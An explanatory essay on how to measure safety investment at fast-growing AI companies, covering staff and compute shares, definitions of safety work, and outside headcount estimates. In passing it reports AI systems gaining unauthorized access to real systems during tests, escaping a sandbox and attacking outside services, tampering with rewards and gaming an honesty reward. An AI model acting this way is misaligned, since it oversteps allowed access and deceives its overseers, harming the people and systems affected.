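# Absolute and Proportional Safety Investment at Fast-Growing AI Companies

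## What the two measures are and why growth separates them

Safety investment at an AI company is the staff, computing power and money it puts into work intended to stop its AI models from causing harm. The two common measures are absolute safety investment, which is the amount itself in people, chips or dollars, and the safety share, which is that amount divided by a stated total, such as all the company's staff or all the computing power it uses for research. At a company of stable size, the two measures move together. But the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have grown very fast since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and some have multiplied their staff, computing power and revenue within a couple of years. A company growing that fast can add safety staff every month while its safety share falls.

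Judging whether a fast-growing AI company is neglecting safety requires knowing each developer's actual figures for safety investment and what distorts them in comparisons between a small company and the large one it became, or between one developer and another. It also requires knowing which measure, the amount or the share, bears on the risk of harm.

### The companies and what they spend

According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the nonprofit Epoch AI, the five AI developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and two divisions of much larger companies, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their main expense besides people is compute, the computing power that comes from specialized chips and the data centers around them. Research compute is used to develop models, through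 both experiments and the long training runs that produce new models. Inference compute is used to run finished models to answer users or carry out tasks, and companies need more of it as they gain customers.

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, based on assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using at each point. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending.

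More is known about Anthropic's finances because in the autumn of 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, 58 percent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the filing as cited by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this was more than five times the headcount at the end of 2024, so the company must have had about a thousand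 employees then, or slightly fewer.

Before the filing, outsiders had to rely on leaks. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, using projections reported by the technology news site The Information. The filing's total is 30 percent higher. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the projections started from a loss before depreciation and similar charges. Still, anyone who had divided a safety budget by the lower total would have overstated the safety share by 30 percent. For the two divisions inside larger companies, outsiders have to estimate even the total. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with internal systems such as content recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's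 total compute.

### The arithmetic of amount and share

Write S for the amount of safety investment and T for the total. The safety share is

s = S / T

and between an earlier date (0) and a later one (1) it changes by the ratio of two growth factors:

s₁ / s₀ = (S₁ / S₀) / (T₁ / T₀)

Safety's share therefore falls whenever the total grows by a larger factor than safety does, however much safety grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew around fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a safety program at OpenAI would have had to quadruple its compute each year to keep its share. If it had tripled its compute each year instead, it would have ended the two years with nine times as much compute but only about 56 percent of its original share.

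An equivalent test for staff, often easier to apply, compares the fraction of net hires (hires minus departures) who work on safety with the company's existing safety share. The overall share falls if that fraction is lower and rises if it is higher. A company can therefore lower its safety share without moving anyone out of safety, by hiring more heavily elsewhere.

A company's safety share can also rise while its number of safety staff falls. If a company cuts its total staff from 5,000 to 3,000 and its safety staff from 300 to 240, its safety share rises from 6 to 8 percent, but it has 60 fewer safety workers. Few people would call that an improvement based on the percentage alone.

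### An invented company

A hypothetical company starts with 300 staff, 27 of whom work on safety. Some years later, it has 5,000 staff, 300 of whom work on safety.

| | Early | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 300 | 5,000 | 16.7 times as many |
| Safety staff | 27 | 300 | 11.1 times as many |
| All other staff | 273 | 4,700 | 17.2 times as many |
| Safety share of staff | 9% | 6% | down by a third |
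| Other staff per safety worker | 10.1 | 15.7 | up by 55% |

The company and a critic can use the same four numbers to make different, accurate claims. The company can say that its safety staff has grown elevenfold, and the critic can say that the share of its people who work on safety has fallen by a third. The critic might add that only 273 of the 4,700 people the company added, or 5.8 percent, went into safety, and that it would need 450 safety workers to match the proportion it had when it was small, 150 more than it has. The company could answer that 300 people can take on projects that 27 could not have staffed.

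The gap between the two growth rates also doesn't have to look dramatic. If this expansion took four years at an even pace, total staff grew by 102 percent a year and safety staff by 83 percent. Safety's share of staff fell from 9 percent to 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and finally 6 percent. In any one of those years, a manager would have seen the safety team nearly double, and would have noticed its falling share only by comparing it with the rest of the company.

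Public argument about real developers follows the same pattern. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), argued from proportion when she likened investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. But her estimate, which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives as 373 of more than 11,000 people at four developers, is a share of staff, not of money. Companies tend to argue from the amount, or from no number at all. In a prospectus passage that Rai quotes, Anthropic expresses confidence that "our investments in safety techniques" will let it manage the risks of using AI to build AI. The passage gives neither the sum invested nor a total to compare it with.

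The critic and the company in the invented case agree on every fact but disagree about what safety work has to keep pace with. Some of the work plausibly comes in fixed amounts. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes a certain number of testers, and that number doesn't rise if the company doubles its sales force. Other work plausibly grows with the company, because more researchers run more experiments that somebody should check, and more customers find more ways to misuse a product. Someone who thinks mostly of the fixed work will look at the 300, while someone who thinks mostly of the growing work will look at the 6 percent.

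### What to divide by

So far "the total" has mostly meant all staff. Analysts use at least six totals, or denominators, and the same safety effort can be a large share of one and a tiny share of another.

Total headcount is the easiest denominator to find, but it includes salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. This matters now because the developers are hiring many salespeople. Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that, within a year, sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. If the invented company hired 500 salespeople, its safety share would drop from 6 percent to about 5.5 percent without any change to its safety projects.

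Comparing safety workers only with research staff, the colleagues who study and build the models, leaves out salespeople. This comes closer to measuring the balance between safety research and capability research (research meant to make models more capable), provided that the company says whom it counts as a researcher.

Safety's share can also be measured in research compute instead of staff. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic put its safety effort at about 6 percent of research compute for a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already made the allocation of compute one of three public measures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) relays the company's caution that safety research usually needs less compute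 than training very large models. A company can therefore devote a low share of its compute and a higher share of its staff to safety, and both figures can be accurate.

All compute includes inference as well as research compute, so the safety share falls when customers use the product more, even if the research program stays the same. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses this denominator in two hypothetical company disclosures. Capability research takes 66 percent of all compute in the first and 20 percent in the second, where the company is deliberately slowing down and 51 percent serves customers. It is also debatable which machines count, because cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may have no operational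 control over those machines and so could not switch them to research. Epoch AI estimates that counting them would raise either company's total by around a quarter.

Spending combines the cost of people and chips in one figure. Compute already takes more than half of Anthropic's budget, so a safety program made up mostly of people will tend to look small by comparison.

Safety spending as a share of revenue shows how much of its income a company puts back into safety, but the share changes with both sales and accounting methods. Anthropic records all the revenue from cloud partners' sales of its models as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the equivalent sales, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Two companies with identical customers and safety budgets could therefore have reported quite different safety shares of revenue.

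These denominators grow at different speeds, so the choice between them matters most at the fastest-growing companies. Anthropic's filing shows that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 percent on a year earlier, nearly fifteenfold, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300 percent, or fourfold, Hindustan Times reported. Suppose, for illustration, that its safety budget had grown fivefold over the same twelve months. Safety spending would then have risen by a quarter relative to the compute bill but fallen by two thirds relative to revenue.

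Revenue can also grow faster than headcount. Anthropic took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If the company had kept safety staff at a constant percentage of its workforce and paid them the same salaries, their payroll would still have fallen by almost four fifths as a share of revenue that year.

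## What counts as safety work

The numerator in any proportional measure of safety investment is the amount of safety work, and that amount depends on which activities are counted. Developers and their critics have not agreed on a list, but seven kinds of work are common candidates.

Alignment research aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, and to detect when it doesn't. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, to see how far the bad habits would spread. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, which can help explain why it acted as it did. During tests that should have had no internet connection, versions of Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company then began inspecting the models' internal states for signs that they had identified the systems as real. *Improving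 our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes both examples.

Dangerous-capability testing measures what harm a model could do, either through misuse or on its own. The tests that went wrong were of this kind. Evaluators were running Claude without its usual safeguards to find out how well it could attack computers. Misuse safeguards are protections on a model that customers already use. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block requests for things like malware. Information security protects the company's own systems, including the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

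Trust and safety staff protect users from fraud, abuse and harmful content, as they do at social media companies. OpenAI's new protections for teenagers are an example of this work. Policy staff work on laws and standards. Anthropic describes this task as proposing a workable way for governments to manage AI risks and arguing for it.

The developers group these activities differently. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap divides its public safety goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The *Safety* section of OpenAI's newsroom includes the teen protections and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, while security has a separate heading. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Cyber as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents" but filed it under products. Newsroom categories don't show how a company spends its money, but anyone counting safety staff also has to decide which work belongs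 under safety.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes "forward" alignment, which uses training and design to make a model safe, from "backward" alignment, which uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls to limit harm from an imperfectly aligned model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a more general criterion, that alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do. On that view, the 0.1 percent of cases that a model fails are more informative than the 99.9 percent that it passes. The criterion works less well for dangerous-capability testing, because a tester who finds that a model can write a working cyberattack has shown what the model can do. A capability researcher could report the same result as progress.

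### Narrow and broad lists

Suppose the hypothetical company with 5,000 staff has 300 safety workers who do alignment research, interpretability, dangerous-capability testing and misuse safeguards. It also employs people in security, trust and safety, and policy, whom it has not counted so far. Including them would raise its safety headcount, so the total depends on what the company counts as safety work.

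| | Early (300 staff) | Later (5,000 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 16 | 90 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 30 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 4 | 40 |
| Misuse safeguards | 3 | 140 |
| Information security | 5 | 160 |
| Trust and safety | 3 | 200 |
| Policy | 1 | 40 |
| **Narrow list** (alignment and interpretability) | 20 (6.7%) | 120 (2.4%) |
| **Middle list** (adds testing and misuse safeguards) | 27 (9%) | 300 (6%) |
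| **Broad list** (all seven) | 36 (12%) | 700 (14%) |

The same company has 2.4, 6 or 14 percent of its staff in safety, depending on the list used. The share fell by almost two thirds on the narrow list but rose by a sixth on the broad one. I chose the numbers to produce this result, but the pattern is realistic, because misuse safeguards, security, and trust and safety tend to grow with the number of customers, and a young research company has few customers.

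Real hiring announcements can be just as broad. *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse ranging from nuclear weapons development to financial fraud. All 32 would count as safety staff under the broad definition, and possibly none under the narrow one.

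People also count safety staff for different reasons. Someone worried mainly that a future model will escape its developer's control will want to know about the 120. A regulator concerned with fraud or children's use of chatbots has good reason to include the 200 in trust and safety. A company can mislead someone asking about loss of control by giving a total that includes the trust and safety staff.

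### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's repair of its training tasks in the spring of 2026 counts as safety work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which developers call environments, and receives a reward for success. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to collect the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, then in development, after noticing that the model was addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them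 only after repairs.

Anthropic also tested what such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is evidence that the repairs reduced a real danger, though the flawed tasks were far more concentrated than in an ordinary training run. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

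But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to fix the environments, because code that passes the tests without working is no use to a paying customer. The people who had built the environments did much of the fixing, and it is unclear whether the time they spent on it should count as safety work.

One approach is to ask what the company would have done if it cared only about sales, and count only the effort beyond that. This suits a critic who wants to know how much a company is willing to give up for safety. Someone who wants to know how well the public is protected would count all the weeks, whatever the motive. Anthropic had to adopt a rule for such dual-purpose work when it measured its compute. The freeze also held up new training tasks for a month, a sacrifice that no staff count would include.

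Some safety work also makes models more capable, an effect called spillover. The best-known attempt to measure something close to it is *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which examined whether safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything separate from general ability. The paper combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the amount of compute used in training. The correlation was high for alignment, truthfulness and scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check), and relatively low for bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Scores on the sycophancy and weaponization risk benchmarks were negatively correlated with capability.

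These results concern tests and provide little information about what safety staff do. Safety scores could rise with capability even if safety researchers had contributed nothing, and a high correlation doesn't show how much capability an hour of alignment research adds. The results do weaken the case for using rising benchmark scores as evidence that safety work is effective.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using this correlation to limit spillover from a fund for alignment work. The fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with the capabilities score, ρ, stays below a threshold set with a margin under a critical value. A ρ of 0 means no spillover. In the model, the critical value falls as the safety gap widens, so the fund can tolerate less spillover when more alignment work is needed. This result depends on a simplifying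 approximation. The rule also needs an estimate of ρ for each project, whereas Ren and colleagues estimated correlations for benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that nobody can cleanly separate capability from alignment, and gives interpretability as an example of work that serves both.

Some safety work does little to improve a company's products. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that certain safety advances give a company almost no competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Companies have the least commercial reason to fund this kind of work, so spending on it is better evidence of their priorities than the same sum spent on research that also improves the product.

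Alignment work, which appears on even the narrowest list of safety work, can also increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control over a model's behavior may make the model less likely to turn against people but more useful to a malicious user. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this danger.

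### Borrowed and temporary staff

In early April 2026, months before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

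The 150 engineers would be nearly 3 percent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, and presumably a larger share of its staff in April. How many of them were doing safety work is less clear. A narrow definition of safety work would exclude them all. A broad one would include those in security, but reliability work mostly keeps the service running, and privacy work mostly protects customers' data. Anthropic did not say how many worked in each area. Even the security work had two purposes, since a stolen model could endanger the public and cause the company a large loss.

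The count also depends on when it is taken. In March, a count of people doing this work would have included none of the 150 engineers, and by August most had gone back. Counting time instead of people avoids this problem. If the engineers stayed for three months on average, which is my assumption, they supplied about 37 person-years of work. A count based on job titles might have missed them even in May, because a product engineer on loan probably keeps the same title.

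Fellows, researchers taken on for a fixed term, also regularly complicate counts of safety staff. A company that hosts two groups of 40 safety fellows a year, for six months each, could report 80 people over the year, 40 at any one time, or none if it counts only permanent employees.

People who don't work for a company can also do safety work inside it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to evaluate its models using some of the internal resources its own researchers use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, or two person-years. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's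 largest reinforcement learning run. Most people would call this safety work at OpenAI, but it adds nobody to OpenAI's headcount, and it is valuable partly because the assessors work for somebody else.

### Dedicated and embedded work at OpenAI

Dedicated safety staff are people whose main job is safety work, usually in a named team. Embedded safety work is done by people in research, product or engineering teams, as Anthropic's borrowed engineers did for a few months. OpenAI has repeatedly moved work out of dedicated teams. In 2024, it dissolved its Superalignment team and folded the remaining members into its broader research effort (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose members took other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

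A larger change came in July, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, in a new role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* quotes a memo to staff in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

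In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The timing drew attention because OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report, saying that the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its own earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro had left his post as the team's head.

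The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. A count of Preparedness staff by team would therefore be zero under the newspaper's account and the full number under OpenAI's, with no known difference in the work.

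A count based on staff labels can misstate how much safety work a company does. Suppose the invented company breaks up its 40-person testing team and moves the members into research groups. Its count of dedicated safety staff falls from 300 to 260. If all 40 keep testing full time, the company has lost no safety work. If their new managers give them other tasks two days a week, their testing falls to the equivalent of 24 full-time people, but the dedicated count is still 260.

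The work can also change while the count stays the same. If a testing team keeps its size while the company releases twice as many models, each model gets half as much of the team's time, which is the kind of pressure Chen's memo described. Departures at least remove people from both measures, and OpenAI has lost several senior ones. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Heidecke, the former Mission Alignment head Joshua Achiam, the former safety lead Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, so her departure left it with none. How much ethical review its other staff do is much harder to find out.

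Outsiders can rarely see embedded safety work, which gives some support to developers who object to outside staff counts. For the same reason, outsiders can't check a company's claim that embedded work has made up for a smaller team.

The case for integration is that safety staff who arrive at the end of development find problems after colleagues have already made most of the decisions, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains. Chen said the merger would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the late-July changes to preparedness work in similar terms. Anthropic's training repairs give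 this argument some support. The flaws were in individual environments, and the people who had built those environments were well placed to fix them. A team that tested only finished models would have seen the effects of the flaws without finding their cause.

The argument for a separate safety team is that it can act as a counterweight to colleagues whose job is to make models more capable and release them quickly. Since OpenAI's merger, one executive has been responsible for both research and safety, so she may have to weigh a research deadline against a safety objection from her own staff. Problems can also persist when warnings have too little force. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' warnings about training environments, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

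A separate safety team is a weak check if its members are afraid to object. After OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. They are in a dispute with the company, but their point applies whether safety researchers are embedded or on a separate team, since an embedded researcher who can delay a launch is a stronger check than a separate team that can't.

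David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. By that reasoning, a company should want both embedded safety work and a separate team to check it. Anthropic's push in April relied on both, using a dedicated security team with the authority to interrupt research and 150 engineers who normally built products. A count of dedicated staff would have missed those engineers.

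## Estimates of how many staff work on safety

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI don't publish how many of their staff work on safety, and they refused to tell a journalist who asked in early 2026. Most available figures come from outsiders who search public records. A few come from former employees, and almost none come from the companies.

### The Glass.ai count

The journalist was Parmy Olson, whose Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026 compared the number of safety staff at the four developers with their total staff. After the companies turned her down, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. The firm identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4 percent of an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

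Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, according to a column in Mint. It defined this work generously, including making AI tools follow human values, keeping them secure, and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many technical employees at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they work on, and Glass.ai included people with such titles if they might be working on safety. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws in a company's systems.

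Bug bounty participants are mostly outsiders who are unlikely to work full time on safety at the company that pays them, and fellows may not be on the payroll either. If the 373 include people who are not counted in the 11,000, the percentage is too high, but Olson did not break the 373 down by type of worker.

The people Glass.ai missed probably matter more. Someone who works full-time on finding reward hacking may have a profile that mentions only reinforcement learning, and someone else may have no public profile. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably overlooked relevant staff at every firm and called the result a rough approximation.

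OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and all again declined to provide better ones. xAI didn't reply. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and a Google DeepMind spokeswoman referred to an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff at Anthropic "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The second objection is more serious. Any outside count will miss safety work embedded in other teams, but Glass.ai was trying to find the people who do safety work all day.

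Olson suggested that the lack of official numbers was a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. That inference is weak, because these companies are secretive about most things, including how they build their models and what data they use. They may also fear that critics would hold them to any ratio they published. Still, if Anthropic had employed 600 safety staff when an outsider estimated 119, it could have answered the criticism by publishing the real figure.

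Anthropic's 119 is the only figure in the column for an individual company, and it leaves 254 safety staff for the other three combined. Anthropic's total staff in March 2026, when the column appeared, has to be interpolated. If the company grew at an even pace from about 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, it had about 3,200 that month, and 3.7 percent of them worked on safety. The other three would then have had roughly 7,800 employees, 3.3 percent of them in safety. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is much smaller than the likely error in either figure. Anthropic doesn't stand out in this count, although its founders left OpenAI to build a more safety-focused company. It could still have a real lead if its safety staff are harder to identify from public profiles than those of its rivals.

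The companies insist that the count is too low, so the table shows how the share would change if Glass.ai had missed half or two thirds of the safety staff. The total is also uncertain because Olson gave it only as "more than 11,000". The last column shows the shares for a total of 13,000.

| Safety staff at the four developers | Share of 11,000 | Share of 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 373 (as counted) | 3.4% | 2.9% |
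| 746 (doubled) | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 1,119 (tripled) | 10.2% | 8.6% |

If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for every one it found, the true number would be three times its count, and about nine in ten employees of the four companies would still work on something else. Safety staff would make up a fifth of employees only if the true number were about 2,200, almost six times the count.

The estimate could plausibly double, at least at Anthropic. A May 2026 count that included all 150 product engineers the company had borrowed for its security push would have found more than twice as many people there as Glass.ai did, though much of the added work would count as safety only under the broadest definition. Counting only technical staff in the denominator could also double the share. If half of the 11,000 staff were researchers and engineers, the original 373 would be 6.8 percent of technical staff.

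The 3.4 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that safety staff are a small minority at these companies, but it does not reliably show which company has the largest share. Glass.ai made only one count, so the figure also does not show whether the share is rising or falling.

### Counting researchers across the whole field

Other estimates cover the whole AI safety field, in which the developers are a few organizations among many. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the field at about 400 full-time researchers, of whom about 300 did technical work and 100 did non-technical work such as governance research. McAleese wanted the number because one more person adds more value in a neglected field than in a crowded one. That reasoning depends on the absolute number of people, so he did not need to compare it with any organization's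 total staff.

His estimate was higher than most earlier ones, which ranged from about 50 technical researchers in 2020 to about 150 in 2022. For one of these, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, simply multiplied about ten research groups by about ten researchers each to get 100. He compared them with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable, which would put safety at about 0.1 percent of the combined workforce. However, the 100,000 figure covered far more people than the staff of the frontier developers.

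McAleese built his estimate partly by adding up organizations and partly by examining published work. His code, *ai safety scraping scripts*, collects posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, along with OpenAI's and DeepMind's publications and their authors. Someone then marks by hand whether each OpenAI paper is related to safety and adds any missing authors. This is a sensible way to find researchers at a company that won't disclose how many it has. But because it relies on papers, it would miss an engineer who builds classifiers and never publishes, and could count a capability researcher who helped with one safety paper as a safety researcher.

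The result also depends on who counts as a researcher. In a discussion of his 2022 post, McAleese listed 40 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. His 2025 table lists 10 for the same center. Another analyst later adjusted McAleese's 2022 categories and estimated a mean of 267 technical safety researchers worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 110 to 552. That range spans a factor of five, and a count for one secretive company is unlikely to be much more precise.

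In September 2025, McAleese updated his estimate to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 altogether. He used Gemini Deep Research, Google's automated research tool, to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The technical list had 70 organizations. He fitted a curve to the data and found that the number of technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year. His 2022 model had predicted 484 for 2025, while the new list had 620 people at organizations that were still active. The list has flaws. For example, the nonprofit Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

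The list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, with no entry for xAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85, about a seventh of the technical field. That is 0.8 percent of the 11,000 staff that Olson used, compared with 3.4 percent for the 373. The two counts are about six months apart, and hiring during that time accounts for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from their different definitions.

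McAleese's readers questioned these figures. One was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small and asked how he had chosen them. McAleese replied that he had based them partly on the companies' research agendas and published output, and had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team. He accepted that he might have underestimated both companies because they had grown so quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which could add substantially to the total.

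Another reader argued that the exercise measured the number of people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. Many academics do safety research without using the label, so the reader expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount, and McAleese agreed that such people were missing. A reader also objected that the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but left out other frontier companies with safety and governance teams. McAleese promised to add more of them. The list now has 10 non-technical staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but still none for Anthropic, which has a policy team.

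McAleese's estimate of 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI looks especially low. In a survey response published in July 2026, OpenAI named eight subteams and projects in technical safety research, including preparedness, mechanistic interpretability and alignment evaluations. Fifteen people would be fewer than two for each. OpenAI may have expanded after the estimate, and some people may work on several projects, but the true number in 2025 was probably higher than 15. McAleese's figures for the developers are best read as the size of the visible core of research teams, which is consistent with his explanation of the method.

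### Figures from insiders and companies

Former employees can sometimes describe changes in a team that are hard to detect from outside. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, as saying that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. By his count, the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. McAleese listed a similar number, 15, at OpenAI a year later, although the two counts may not cover the same roles.

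Kokotajlo knew the people involved, so his account has an advantage over a search of LinkedIn. But he had left OpenAI and become one of its critics, and he had to decide for himself who belonged to the group he was describing. The fraction also covers departures from only one kind of safety work. It leaves out misuse safeguards and trust and safety, where OpenAI could have been hiring. The share of staff doing long-term safety research would have fallen more than the number did. If a group loses half its members while the rest of the company grows by half, the group's share of staff falls by about two thirds.

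The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices twice a year and sends them a questionnaire.

The questionnaire for the next summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) invited companies to describe each team that worked mainly on technical safety research and to give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers. Companies were to assign each person to one primary team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from longer-term research. These instructions would have settled much of the question of whom to count, at least for dedicated technical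 staff.

Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number for its safety staff. It reported more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on product safety. OpenAI listed its subteams. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams, and Meta named its preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and its AI security team. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

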